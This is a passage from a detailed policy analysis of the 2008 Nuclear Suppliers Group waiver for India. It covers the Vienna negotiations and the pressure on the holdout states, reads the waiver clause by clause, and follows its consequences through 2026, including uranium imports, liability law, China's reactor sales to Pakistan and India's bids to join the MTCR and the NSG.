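As Varadarajan reported in *NSG waiver enables member states to provide India full civil nuclear cooperation*, small committees worked on the disputed passages through Friday, and the Americans took each new wording across the Danube to the Indian delegation. A senior Indian official said India approved a final draft shortly before 11.30 p.m. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand still objected, and China said it needed clearance from Beijing. The meeting broke up at about 2 a.m.

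The best account of the pressure on a holdout comes from Ireland. On Friday, Bush and the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, telephoned the Irish prime minister, Brian Cowen. The French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, sent him a letter pointing out that 25 of the EU's 27 members supported the waiver. An unnamed source told Fitzgerald (*Ireland's 'David' succumbs to nuclear 'Goliaths'*) that Bush was friendly and made no threats. The prospect of Indian investment also influenced the Irish government.

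Austrian diplomats warned the Irish that three opponents were too few and too exposed, and New Zealand gave similar signals. "Ireland never considered going it alone," the source said.

In law, the number of opponents made no difference, since one veto was as good as six. It made a great deal of difference to the cost of using the veto. Suppose that wrecking the deal would cost its opponents *C* in lost goodwill and business, shared equally among *k* of them, and that holding out is worth *v* to each. A government then holds out only while

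*v* > *C*/*k*.

When six opponents become three, each one's share of the burden of holding out doubles, and if two more give in, the last one's share triples. Once one government gives in, the others can therefore follow one after another, even if all six would gladly have held out together and none has changed its mind about the waiver. This is a simplification, since the burdens would not have been equal, but participants described much the same thing. The Indian official said that the holdouts were a problem as long as they were a group, and that none of them "wanted to be the last man standing". A diplomat from the six had complained on Friday that the Americans seemed to have "picked off all the easy targets" first.

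By 11 a.m. on Saturday, when the meeting resumed, all the holdouts had agreed or were about to. New Zealand was the last to agree, according to the Indian official. China Daily's *Nuclear supplier countries approve US-India deal* (2008) reported that the members adopted the waiver after about 90 minutes of further talks. A diplomat told Reuters that there was complete silence and no applause.

### What China did

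Two days after the waiver, China's foreign minister, Yang Jiechi, said in New Delhi that his country had done nothing to block it and had played a constructive role. India's national security adviser, M. K. Narayanan, had already complained on television that China's president and prime minister had promised that China would not be a problem, and that it had then sided with the sceptics. Neither man was a neutral witness. Dawn's *India disappointed by China's role* quotes Narayanan, and Space Daily quotes Yang.

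The unnamed diplomats gave conflicting accounts of China's role. One from the six said that China had been silent for weeks and then became "quite active" on Thursday, in ways that did not help the United States. Narayanan said that the Chinese had said nothing themselves and had only supported the naysayers. *Why China did what it did at NSG* (Varadarajan 2008) cites diplomats from several NSG states as saying that China stood by the holdouts until it saw their resistance collapse on Saturday morning. But the Indian official who described that night said that China was the first of the last four to agree. A European envoy thought China's interventions were careful and moderate.

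India formally appealed to China in the early hours of Saturday by telephoning the Chinese ambassador. According to several accounts, Bush also called President Hu Jintao. Varadarajan (2008), in *NSG Update @ 1050 on Saturday*, found only an Indian television report of this call and no official confirmation. He also warned that both the Americans and the opponents of the waiver had an interest in exaggerating China's resistance.

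The accounts agree that China raised objections late in the talks but never said that it would veto the waiver. It may have wanted tougher terms or, as some diplomats suggested, resented being presented with an American decision to change the rules. Either way, China could get what it wanted with less diplomatic risk if Austria, Ireland and New Zealand blocked the waiver. Once those three gave in, China could have blocked it only by defying both India and the United States on its own.

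Yang also hoped that the NSG would "equally address the aspirations of all parties", according to Dawn's *China supported Pakistan at NSG*. Indian newspapers took similar remarks by the Chinese delegation in Vienna as a request for a waiver for Pakistan.

### Reading the waiver clause by clause

The table follows the main disputes through the three texts.

| Issue | First draft, 6 August | Second draft, end of August | Adopted text, 6 September |
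|---|---|---|---|
| Link to India's promises | "In view of" them | "Based on" them | "Based on" them, as repeated on 5 September |
| Indian nuclear test | No procedure of its own | A member may ask for consultations under paragraph 16 | Members must meet if one asks, then act under paragraph 16 |
| ENR transfers | Ordinary guidelines apply | Ordinary guidelines apply | Ordinary guidelines apply, and the text cites the ones on restraint |
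| Review | None | Members report transfers to one another | Members report transfers at each plenary and consult on "all aspects" |
| India's say in new rules | "Participation" in decisions | "Participation", with weaker rights to comment | "Consultations" with the chair |

The text that the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2008) adopted has five paragraphs. The opening paragraph sets out the members' aims, including the widest possible implementation of the NPT's "provisions and objectives". The first draft mentioned only the treaty's objectives. India accepted the addition, although the provisions include the rule that makes it a non-nuclear-weapon state. But the sentence only describes the members' aims and places no obligation on India.

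In paragraph 2 the members have "taken note of steps that India has voluntarily taken" on its promises of 2005, but they do not require India to keep those promises. A lawyer for India would therefore argue that India cannot violate a step the members have only noted.

Paragraph 3 lifts the full-scope safeguards rule for sales to India's safeguarded civil facilities. Goods for the military plants remain forbidden. Every other guideline still applies, and the paragraph names the two that call for restraint in sensitive exports. Naming them was the compromise on ENR, but it gave the six very little because the first draft had already kept all the other guidelines in force.

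The six settled for this partly because of assurances given outside the text. One European diplomat said his government had signed mainly because it was assured that no member currently intended to transfer ENR equipment to India, and that members would consider India's record before approving any sale. The members were also negotiating stricter ENR criteria for all buyers, and one proposal would have excluded countries outside the NPT. The Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* reports that the prospect of such a rule helped the Americans talk others out of an India-specific ban. The group adopted stricter criteria in 2011.

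Under clause 3(e), if India tests a weapon and New Zealand asks for consultations, the other members have to meet, which the second draft had not clearly required. They then follow paragraph 16, establishing the facts and trying to agree on a response. If 44 governments want to end supplies and Russia does not, the group cannot reach a decision and the waiver stands. Each of the 44 can still stop its own exports, because the waiver provides only that members "may" sell, but Russia can continue supplying India.

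The clause does not specify which circumstances justify a meeting, so a member could call one over a test, a suspicious export or a broken safeguards promise. The six could count this as a form of review, but the text has no timetable and no standard for judging India's conduct.

Paragraph 4 deals with the chair's consultations with India. Opponents tried to delete a sentence saying that these consultations would help India carry out changes to the guidelines effectively, but India kept it in. India could use that sentence to argue that it need not follow a new rule if nobody had consulted it. The last paragraph only arranges for the IAEA to circulate the document, which it did as INFCIRC/734.

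### What governments said they had agreed to

When they adopted the waiver, several members made national statements that were much tougher than its text. New Zealand expected that after an Indian test the exemption would "become null and void". Japan said the logical consequence of a test would be to end trade. Ireland put on record its understanding that no member intended to sell India enrichment or reprocessing technology. Germany expected India to go further by helping to bring the test-ban treaty into force and by ending its production of fissile material for weapons. China spoke of balancing non-proliferation against wider access to nuclear energy.

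India described the result differently. *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Singh, 2008) welcomed "full civil nuclear cooperation" and the end of the "technology denial regime" without mentioning any conditions.

Kimball (2008) called the decision a disaster but relied on the national statements to predict that members would very likely end trade with India if it tested a nuclear weapon, and would not sell it enrichment or reprocessing technology. The first prediction is reasonable for the governments that made the statements. But a national statement does not bind other governments, and most of those that made one had few reactors or little fuel to sell. Kimball's list of governments that made statements does not include Russia or France, whose behaviour after a test would matter most.

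In *India Gets NSG Waiver* (Lewis, 2008), the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis warned that Indian officials thought they had secured the fuel and market access that would soften the consequences of a nuclear test, while other governments thought they had secured a promise not to test and a way to isolate India if it did. "One of the two parties is wrong," he concluded. India has not tested since, so it is still not known which party was wrong.

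### Why the holdouts gave in

The merits of the deal explain why nearly every member was ready to accept some kind of exemption. Goff acknowledged from the start that more of India's plants would come under inspection and that India had not spread weapons technology to others. The Irish government was influenced by the support of Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA. But the merits do not explain why the conditions were so weak. The United States argued that India would refuse a cutoff after a test. It could hardly argue that such a cutoff was unreasonable, because its own law required one.

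Ministers in the holdout countries stressed what they had gained. Goff said in Scoop's *Nuclear Suppliers Group approves Indian exemption* (2008) that India's statement had met New Zealand's concerns "to a significant degree". The Irish Times' *Higgins accuses Government of 'rolling over' on Indian nuclear deal* reported that Micheál Martin, Ireland's foreign minister, told parliament his government had accepted the waiver "reluctantly" but had obtained "demonstrable improvements". The table shows improvements, but the result on New Zealand's five conditions was poor. The group did not adopt the cutoff, the fixed review or the return of fuel. It repeated an existing guideline on ENR and noted India's 2005 promise on the additional protocol.

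Pressure seems to be the main reason Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, the last three to object, gave in when they did. If the Indian official's timing is right, India approved the final draft before midnight on Friday. The three governments rejected it that night and accepted it the next day, and no account describes any important change to the text in between. Over that time, the number of governments still objecting fell and the rank of the people telephoning them rose. One European diplomat said that his country and several others had been "leaned on at the highest levels". A government that has given way has some reason to exaggerate the pressure, but Indian officials, who had no such reason, also credited Washington's late appeals.

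The opening of paragraph 3 was ambiguous enough for governments to give way without admitting it. Goff could tell New Zealanders that the waiver referred to India's undertakings, and Singh could tell Indians that their right to test was intact. A clear text in either direction would have been very hard for one side to accept. New Zealand was close to an election, and the American embassy thought that looking soft on non-proliferation would be political suicide for Goff.

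The calendar probably mattered more than fatigue. Congress expected to sit only until 26 September, and Indian officials said there would be no third meeting. The Carnegie Endowment (2008) argued that both Bush and Singh needed an agreement quickly because their successors would be unlikely to push an unpopular deal very hard. Friday's session lasted sixteen hours, and tired delegates may have stopped arguing over wording, but prime ministers and foreign ministers took the final decisions after the meeting had adjourned.

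Carnegie also thought approval was in some respects inevitable, because small countries could not hold out for long against the United States, France and Russia. But a few more weeks of objections could have been enough to push the decision past the end of the congressional session and perhaps into the next American administration. The deadline therefore gave the six holdouts some leverage as well as putting pressure on them. To use it, at least one of them would have had to take the blame for wrecking the deal, and by Saturday morning none was willing to.

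## After 2008: what the waiver bought and what it cost

Congress approved the 123 agreement within a month of the waiver, and India ordered its first French uranium before the end of 2008. India's leaders also expected a large expansion of nuclear power. In 2007 Singh had called the target of 20 gigawatts by 2020 "modest" and said that international cooperation could double it, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in India*. In 2009 the state-owned Nuclear Power Corporation aimed for 60 gigawatts by 2032, including 40 from pressurised water reactors, the type foreign companies were offering.

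India now has 8.78 gigawatts, and the government expects about 22 by 2032. The fuel came, but most of the foreign reactors did not.

### Uranium from abroad

The Department of Atomic Energy told parliament that India signed early contracts for 300 tonnes of uranium from France, about 2,060 from Russia and 2,100 from Kazakhstan. India later also bought uranium from Uzbekistan and Canada. In March 2026 the department put total imports from 2008-09 to 2024-25 at 18,843 tonnes.

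Reactors running on imported fuel produced 3.7 billion kilowatt-hours in 2009-10 and 39.2 billion in 2024-25, or 69% of India's nuclear output. Total nuclear output rose from 17.0 billion kilowatt-hours in 2007-08 to 56.7 billion in 2024-25. The department attributes this growth to the agreements that followed the waiver.

That gives the waiver slightly too much credit. Russia had agreed to build the first two reactors at Kudankulam long before 2008, and it maintained that the 1992 rule did not cover them. If they run at 80% of capacity, they produce

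2,000 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.8 ≈ 14 billion kilowatt-hours

a year, and Russia would presumably have fuelled them anyway. This leaves about 25 billion kilowatt-hours a year that India would have struggled to produce without the waiver. The true figure is lower if India would otherwise have opened more mines of its own.

India's uranium imports have been uneven. The Department of Atomic Energy's *Uranium Imports* (2025) lists about 2,000 tonnes in 2020-21, nothing in the next two years, and then 600 tonnes from Uzbekistan over two years. The price per tonne tripled over the period, from 6 million rupees to 18 million. India has since signed a contract with the Canadian company Cameco for nearly 22 million pounds of ore concentrate between 2027 and 2035, Outlook Business reports. If that weight refers to uranium oxide, as is usual in the trade, the concentrate contains about 8,500 tonnes of uranium.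 The department expects its safeguarded heavy-water reactors to need about 9,000 tonnes from 2025 to 2033, so this contract could meet most of their demand over a similar period.

Australia took much longer to become a supplier. The waiver had allowed it to sell uranium to India since 2008 but left the decision to Australia, which has about 28% of the world's known recoverable uranium and was reluctant to sell to a country outside the NPT. The two governments signed an agreement in 2014 that took effect in 2015, but they did not settle the administrative arrangement needed to carry it out until 9 July 2026. Dutta (2026), in *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years*, reports that the two prime ministers announced the arrangement in Melbourne. Companies can now negotiate sales, although by September they had announced no contract or quantity.

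### Few foreign reactors

The table shows the main projects that were meant to bring foreign reactors to India.

| Project | Supplier | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kudankulam 1 and 2 | Russia | Running, but agreed before the waiver |
| Kudankulam 3 and 4 | Russia | Under construction, due in 2027 and 2028 instead of 2023 |
| Kudankulam 5 and 6 | Russia | Under construction, due in 2029 and 2030 instead of 2026 and 2027 |
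| Jaitapur | France | Construction not started |
| Kovvada | United States | Construction not started, terms still under discussion |

No foreign reactor that needed the waiver has yet produced electricity in India. Burns's prediction that American companies would do well in the Indian reactor market has not come true so far. Westinghouse is supposed to supply six reactors for Kovvada, but as of December 2024 it had not made a formal commercial offer, according to Business Standard.

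India's own parliament created one of the main obstacles. International practice is to make the operator of a nuclear plant pay for an accident, up to a limit, and to protect the plant's suppliers. India's Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010 also made the operator pay, up to 15 billion rupees, but section 17(b) let the operator recover that money from a supplier whose defective equipment had caused the accident. Section 46 also left other laws in force.

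Section 17(b) let an operator recover from suppliers only what it had paid out, which the Act limited to 15 billion rupees, about 2% of what a pair of Kudankulam reactors now costs. Section 46 was harder to price or insure against because it left room for lawsuits outside that limit. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* describes suppliers' exposure under the old law as open-ended and calls it a key reason for their reluctance to enter the market. The Indian government now agrees that the law delayed commercial agreements for Jaitapur and Kovvada.

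Liability cannot be the whole explanation, since Russia started building four reactors under the same law. Western suppliers also faced financial and political disadvantages. Hibbs (2017) observed in *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* that by 2017 nuclear companies in North America, Europe and Japan were in crises that threatened their survival. Meanwhile, Russian and Chinese state companies were looking for customers across the world.

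Even the Russian projects have gone badly. S&P Global's *New nuclear reactors at India's Kudankulam face 55% cost surge* (August 2026) put the cost of the four new units at $14.4 billion. A ministerial reply published by Aviation & Defence Universe attributes delays in India's nuclear projects to several causes, including late equipment, design changes after the Fukushima accident, the pandemic, contractors' money problems and the war in Ukraine. Some Indian-designed reactors are also years late, which suggests that India would have built slowly under any liability law.

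### The SHANTI Act and the 2026 draft rules

India replaced the liability law in December 2025 with the Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI) Act, which Parliament passed within four days of its introduction. PRS Legislative Research's *The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill* explains what changed. The operator can no longer recover compensation from a supplier merely because equipment was defective. It can recover compensation only if a contract gives it that right or somebody caused the accident deliberately. The operator's maximum liability now ranges from 1 billion to 30 billion rupees, depending on the size of the reactor. Private Indian companies can apply to build and run nuclear plants, which only the state could do before, but companies incorporated abroad cannot.

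Critics object that this protects foreign suppliers at the expense of accident victims. The Wire's *Modi's SHANTI Bill Promises Peace for Nuclear Suppliers* points out that the new law also bars civil courts from matters it assigns to the government, the regulator and special claims bodies. The government still pays any compensation above the operator's limit. So unless the operator has negotiated a right of recovery, Indian operators and taxpayers will bear the cost of an accident caused by a faulty foreign part.

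On 14 August 2026 the government published draft rules for private nuclear power. The Express Tribune's *India opens nuclear sector to proven foreign technology* (2026), a report based on Reuters, says they would allow foreign reactor designs that already have an operating record. A company could get approval in principle to choose a supplier and secure land before it applied for a full licence, and the regulator could stop work at key stages. The rules are still a draft, so it is too early to judge their effect. After negotiating for three years to have foreign barriers removed, India took 15 years to remove one it had created itself.

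### The 2011 rule on enrichment and reprocessing

The NSG narrowed the bargain less than three years after making it. The waiver had let members sell India enrichment and reprocessing (ENR) technology under the group's ordinary guidelines, which at the time called only for restraint by sellers. In June 2011, at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, the members adopted criteria that buyers of this technology should meet, starting with membership of the NPT.

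Varadarajan (2011) argued in *NSG ends India's 'clean' waiver* that only India stood to lose from the NPT criterion. The other countries outside the treaty were Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, and the full-scope safeguards rule already barred nuclear sales to them. The waiver had lifted that rule for India, so the new criterion in effect restored part of the ban. Indian officials had complained of a "rollback" when the United States first circulated the proposal in November 2008, two months after the waiver. Singh had told parliament in 2006 that India would accept safeguards only after suppliers had lifted all restrictions, but by 2011 India had accepted the safeguards and suppliers were bringing back one of the restrictions.

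Members began debating the wider tightening before the India waiver, after the 2003 exposure of the black market run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. World Politics Review's *NSG's India Waiver Highlights Flawed U.S. Approach* recounts that the debate lasted seven years. Some members had given up an India-specific ban in Vienna because they expected a wider rule, and in 2011 they got much of what they wanted.

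India's foreign minister, S. M. Krishna, told parliament that India was not a member of the NSG and therefore not a party to the new rule, and that the 2008 waiver still governed its trade. His *Suo Moto Statement in Lok Sabha* quoted American, French and Russian assurances that nothing had changed. The legal argument was weak, because India had not been a party to the waiver decision either, and the waiver made ENR sales subject to the guidelines that the members had now rewritten. The assurances also did not include a promise to sell.

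India lost little in practice. The rule did not cover reactors or fuel, India already had enrichment and reprocessing plants, and Krishna said foreign technology would merely speed up its programme. *India, ENR and NSG*, from the Indian think tank IDSA, nevertheless argued that India should refuse to join the group if members would not sell it this technology.

India had little say because it was not a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It had a right to be consulted and was on good terms with several governments, but it could not block the change. Argentina and Brazil were members, and the same text accommodates their joint inspection system.

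### China sells Pakistan more reactors

Critics warned in 2008 that China would use India's exemption to justify sales to Pakistan, and China did sell Pakistan more reactors. Before it joined the NSG in 2004, China had built one reactor at Chashma in Punjab and contracted to build another there. Other members accepted these two as existing commitments, an exemption known as grandfathering.

Accounts differ about what China said in 2004 about selling Pakistan more power reactors. People who were present told the Carnegie Endowment that China had said it had no intention of doing so. Hibbs later wrote only that China had not disclosed any such plans. An American official quoted in Arms Control Today's *China, Pakistan Set Reactor Deal* also said that China had declared only the two projects. In all three accounts, the later reactors were not on China's original list.

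In 2010 China told the group that it would supply Chashma-3 and Chashma-4. It argued that these were grandfathered too, because its mid-1980s general nuclear cooperation accord with Pakistan covered them. The NSG's exception for old deals covers contracts, and the companies signed the main construction contract for the two reactors in June 2010, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Pakistan*. China has never shown the group an earlier contract. If a general accord were enough, any supplier with an old cooperation agreement could ignore the 1992 rule indefinitely.

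China did not ask for a waiver, which would have required every member's consent. At the 2010 plenary it gave only vague assurances that its exports would follow the guidelines. The United States objected, but the other members had no common response. One idea, which a Dutch official mentioned in the Arms Control Association's *Chinese-Pakistani Reactor Deal Moves Ahead*, was for China to make a declaration like India's in 2008. The objections had little effect, and by 2017 the group as a whole had stopped pursuing the matter.

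China went on to supply two larger reactors at Karachi and is now building Chashma-5 under a $4.8 billion deal from 2023. The World Nuclear Association's *Pakistan* (2026) lists six Chinese-supplied reactors in operation, four more than the two China had declared in 2004. Pakistan obtained those four without a waiver, while India is still waiting for the first foreign reactor that its waiver made possible.

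These reactors are under IAEA safeguards, although Pakistan's nuclear programme as a whole is not. In 2026 the agency's board unanimously approved inspections for Chashma-5. The board was deciding how to inspect the reactor and had no say over whether the sale broke the NSG's guidelines. *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Board of Governors Approves Safeguards Agreement*, from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, presents the vote as a sign of international confidence, but a government that disliked the sale would still want inspectors there.

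Whether the Indian waiver caused the Chinese sales is less clear. According to Hibbs, Pakistani officials said in 2006 that China meant to sell more reactors but would not announce the sales until the American agreement with India was in place. This suggests that China had already decided to sell, and that the Indian deal affected the timing and gave China political cover. China also did not need the waiver to find a legal argument, because Russia had already defended its Kudankulam sale by citing a 1988 agreement with India. The United States had demanded proof of a contract, and Russia had gone ahead without providing it.

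Pakistan has asked for the same treatment as India since 2005, and China supported it by urging "non-discrimination". The form of the NSG's waiver for India made that demand hard to answer. According to Hibbs, the United States first considered asking the group for an exemption based on criteria that India would have to meet. It then joined France and Russia, which also wanted to sell to India, in insisting on an exception for India alone. With published criteria, members could have told Pakistan what it still had to do. Some had good reasons to treat the two countries differently, above all Khan's sales of weapons technology, but the waiver did not turn those reasons into conditions that Pakistan could eventually meet.

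### Nuclear tests and freed uranium

India has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, so the dispute over what the NSG would do after a test remains unsettled. Supporters of the waiver argued that dependence on foreign fuel would give India more to lose by testing, and it has. But India had already gone ten years without a test before the waiver. Nuclear plants produce only about 3% of India's electricity, according to IDSA's *SHANTI Act and India’s Nuclear Energy Governance Framework*, and India keeps a reserve of imported fuel. A cutoff would be expensive, but a government that thought its security was at stake could bear the expense.

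The critics predicted that imported fuel would let India keep its own uranium for reactors outside safeguards, and this has come true in part. India now divides its supply this way. World Nuclear News' *Indian minister provides uranium, construction updates* quotes the minister responsible as saying that domestic production "adequately" meets the needs of the heavy-water reactors outside IAEA safeguards. India has eight of these reactors, with a combined capacity of about 2,400 megawatts, according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence research institute.

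The output figures give some idea of how much this helped. In 2007-08, when fuel was short, India's reactors produced

17.0 ÷ (4.02 × 8.76) ≈ 48%

of what they would have produced running at full power all year. In 2024-25 India generated 17.5 billion kilowatt-hours without imported fuel. If all of that came from the eight unsafeguarded reactors, they ran at

17.5 ÷ (2.4 × 8.76) ≈ 83%.

Maintenance and new mines may explain some of the improvement. Still, the reactors outside safeguards evidently no longer lack fuel, and India no longer has to divide its own uranium between them and the safeguarded reactors.

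The figures do not show that India used the freed uranium for bombs. Reactors running at 83% of capacity are working as power stations, but they could also be making plutonium for weapons, because operators can refuel this type of reactor without shutting it down. The waiver removed a constraint on the weapons programme, but it is not publicly known how far India took advantage of this, because India does not publish how much uranium its military reactors use or how much weapons material it has made. Tellis may have been right that India did not want to build as many weapons as it could.

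India also kept the prototype fast breeder at Kalpakkam outside safeguards. The reactor started its first chain reaction in April 2026 and could become another source of weapons plutonium. India had begun building it before the deal, so the waiver did not cause its construction, although tougher terms might have opened it to inspectors.

### Two verdicts on the waiver

A common view is that the waiver brought India into the non-proliferation system. The Department of Atomic Energy's *India-US Civil Nuclear Agreement* (2025) says the purpose was to end India's international isolation and reach global nuclear markets, and by that standard it worked. There is also some evidence that it benefited other countries. In a 2006 plan, India promised to put 14 power reactors under safeguards. It now has 17 under safeguards, including an old unit in Rajasthan that the government leaves out of its figures,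 and still has eight outside. India has therefore put all three power reactors it has added since the plan under safeguards, although the plan left that choice to India.

India had a practical reason to put reactors under international inspection, since only safeguarded reactors can use imported fuel. The arrangement is more likely to last because it does not depend on goodwill. However, the inspections do not limit what India does at other sites, and inspecting a power reactor is less useful to other states when the country has a separate weapons programme than when it has no weapons.

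The opposite view is that the waiver taught governments that the rules are looser for powerful states. There is good evidence for this in the NSG's own conduct. The United States won an exception for a country it wanted as a partner, and the other members gave way without getting the main conditions they had asked for. China then sold reactors to its own partner without asking for an exception. In Hibbs's account, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to keep their rivalry out of the group during the Cold War, but the question of India brought great-power rivalry into it.

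Russia had already tested the rules by supplying fuel to India, so the 2008 waiver did not start the rules' decline. Members got Russia to stop in 2004, but after the waiver it was more awkward for them to tell China that full-scope safeguards were indispensable.

Critics also feared that non-nuclear states would become less willing to accept new limits. This prediction is the hardest to test. A government that felt cheated by the waiver would probably also have resented the nuclear powers' failure to disarm, as Brazil does, and nobody can know whether it would have accepted new limits if the six holdouts had blocked the waiver in Vienna.

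## 2010 to 2026: one group admits India and the other does not

After receiving its waiver, India also wanted membership. In November 2010 President Barack Obama endorsed its admission to the NSG, the MTCR and two other export control groups: the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use technology, and the Australia Group, which covers goods that could help make chemical or biological weapons. India has since joined all of them except the NSG.

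NSG members met in Seoul on 23 and 24 June 2016 and did not agree to admit India. On 27 June, India became the 35th member of the MTCR. Both groups decide by consensus, and the United States backed India in both. All 34 governments that admitted India to the MTCR also belonged to the NSG.

### Italy, two marines and the MTCR

India applied to the MTCR in June 2015, and members considered its bid in Rotterdam that October. *India's Bid to Join Missile Regime Fails* (Davenport, 2015) cites an official at the meeting who said that Italy had blocked the application, probably because of a dispute unrelated to missiles.

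In 2012 two Italian marines guarding an oil tanker, the *Enrica Lexie*, shot dead two Indian fishermen. The marines said they thought the ship was under attack. Indian prosecutors accused them of murder, and Italy disputed India's right to try them. One marine later fell ill and went home. The other, Salvatore Girone, was still in custody at the Italian embassy in New Delhi when the MTCR met.

Accounts differ on what Italy did at the meeting, which ended without a consensus. The Lowy Institute's *What India has learnt about export control politics* reports that a British official who was there later said Italy had neither objected to India's application nor announced that it would block it. The paper adds that India had persuaded a majority of members that it was better to have India inside, but had not foreseen that an unrelated dispute could decide the matter.

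Nine other countries were also trying to join, and none succeeded. Russia objected to several in eastern Europe, including Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. The MTCR had not admitted anyone since Bulgaria in 2004, so applications normally failed.

The quarrel eased the following spring. On 29 April 2016 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague ruled on Girone's return, and in late May India's Supreme Court carried out the ruling. Girone flew home on 28 May, as Reuters' *Italian Marine Held Over Enrica Lexie Shooting Allowed to Return Home* reported. He was to wait there while the tribunal decided which country had jurisdiction.

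Instead of waiting for the next plenary, the Dutch chair of the MTCR then took the unusual step of writing to members to suggest that they welcome India, and gave them ten days to object. "If you don't say anything, it is taken as approval," Brazil's ambassador explained in The Wire's *India Set to Be Member of Missile Technology Control Regime* (2016). The period ended on Monday 6 June, and diplomats told Busvine of Reuters that nobody had objected.

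If the ten days ended on 6 June, they began on about 27 May, the day before Girone left India. Indian sources told The Hindu that with the marine back in Rome, Italy was "no longer blocking the consensus". This strongly suggests that his release and Italy's change of position were linked. It does not prove a trade, because the release came through two courts. However, the Italian Foreign Ministry's *Italian Marines* describes weeks of cooperation between the governments over the terms of the release. The silent procedure also made it easier for Italy to give way, since it only had to let a deadline pass.

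Shortly before the deadline, on 2 June, India made one new commitment by subscribing to the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement whose 138 members promise restraint in developing ballistic missiles and give notice of launches. Any state may join, and India had been notifying Pakistan of its missile tests since 2005, so the commitment was a small one. Argentina and South Africa had given up their large rockets to get into the MTCR, but India kept its nuclear missiles. The United States supported India, although it had said in 1993 that it would support only newcomers that gave up such programmes.

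India had complained that being outside the MTCR hurt its space programme, although membership carries no right to buy. According to an official familiar with the bid, cited in the Arms Control Association's *India Joins Ballistic Missile Initiatives* (2016), one of India's main motives for joining such groups was to look like a responsible state and so strengthen its application to the NSG.

### The application to the Nuclear Suppliers Group

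India did not apply until May 2016, although the United States had circulated a "Food for Thought" paper on Indian membership in 2011 and NSG members had discussed their relationship with India at every plenary since. IDSA's *India and the NSG Membership* points to a technical reason for the delay. India had written to the IAEA in 2008 to say that it followed the group's guidelines, but it had not asked the agency to publish the letter, as the NSG requires of formal adherents. It corrected this on 9 May 2016 and applied the next day.

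Pakistan sent its own letter of adherence on 18 May and applied on 19 May. Participants later said that China had encouraged Pakistan to apply in parallel with India (Hibbs 2024, *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*).

American and Indian leaders lobbied hard for India's admission. On 3 June Secretary of State John Kerry wrote to several doubtful governments, asking them to "agree not to block consensus". Prime Minister Narendra Modi travelled to Switzerland and Mexico, and on 23 June, as the plenary opened, he raised the matter with President Xi Jinping in Tashkent. India's foreign secretary was in Seoul, talking to delegations outside the meeting, which he could not attend.

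China tried to stop the members from discussing India. On 7 June its ambassador in Vienna wrote to the group's chair, the Argentine diplomat Rafael Grossi, that the NSG needed more general discussion before it could review "any specific non-NPT state" (Kimball 2016, *Nuclear Suppliers Divided on Indian Bid*). In Seoul, China spent five hours of the first day raising procedural obstacles. Members then held a three-hour evening session on states outside the NPT in general, and many used it to speak about India.

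The NSG does not publish who said what. *India Stumbles at NSG Door, Blames One Country for Tripping It Up*, in The Wire, cites sources who said about 30 governments spoke in India's favour, 38 backed it in all, and seven or eight wanted a transparent procedure first. Brazil and Turkey asked for criteria before any decision, according to The Hindu, while Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and Switzerland raised the NPT. Those four had been among the six holdouts in 2008.

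India's spokesman, Vikas Swarup, blamed "one country" for the result and argued that the others could not really oppose India if they were discussing procedure. But a government that wanted to stop an application without offending the applicant would also discuss procedure. Switzerland had promised Modi its support earlier that month and raised questions anyway. Kimball's diplomatic sources said that some of India's public supporters had joined China in asking for more consultations, so the figure of 38 probably overstates India's support.

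China denied opposing India's admission. Wang Qun, who led its delegation, said in an interview published by the Chinese Foreign Ministry that no country's entry had been on the agenda, so nobody could be for or against it. But China had worked to keep it off the agenda. Wang also called NPT membership a "mandatory standard" and warned that repeated exceptions would make the non-proliferation system collapse.

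Wang was wrong on the first point, since the treaty is only one of the factors that members consider. France, a founder of the group, joined the NPT only in 1992, and Brazil also joined the NSG before the treaty. The warning about exceptions is stronger, though it was awkward coming from a government that was selling reactors to Pakistan. By 2016 every member of the NSG was a party to the NPT, and India and Pakistan were the first outsiders with nuclear weapons to apply for membership. One representative also worried that admitting India would force members to reconsider which countries their guidelines meant by "nuclear-weapon state".

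A government could also accept the waiver but hesitate over membership, because membership would give India more. Hibbs (2016), in *Club Rules*, infers that most members in 2008 considered the waiver much less significant than membership, which would let India shape the rules of nuclear trade and would support its claim to equal status with the permanent members of the Security Council.

### Judging India alone or writing rules for everyone

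India asks the NSG to judge it on its own record. Pakistan and China want members to agree on criteria for every state outside the NPT before considering any individual applicant. Analysts call the first approach merit-based and the second criteria-based.

India argues first that the two applicants differ. A. Q. Khan's network in Pakistan supplied enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Unlike India, Pakistan has not separated its civil plants from its military ones, and it has no record in any of the other export control groups. The NSG's factors are loose enough that members can weigh such differences.

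Batool (2023), in *Player or pawn?*, makes the Pakistani case for criteria. Batool argues that judging states on merit leaves room for favouritism, since governments can find merit in a friendly state, and gives the 2008 waiver as the example. One can accept this argument and still think Pakistan would fail any sensible test.

Some Western critics of the waiver also favoured common rules. In 2011 a Carnegie Endowment proposal listed fourteen conditions that any state outside the NPT should meet before joining the NSG, partly to correct the inequality that India's exemption had created.

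The outcome also depends on who writes the criteria. If members copied the promises that India made before the waiver, India would pass at once and Pakistan would fail. If they required a halt to making weapons material, neither country would accept. If they required NPT membership, as Wang did in Seoul, both would have to disarm first. By September 2016 China was describing its position differently. It wanted a "non-discriminatory formula applicable to all the non-NPT states", followed by a second stage for individual countries. Such a formula would be pointless if every applicant had to sign the treaty, so China had either softened its demand for NPT membership or found a slower way to pursue it.

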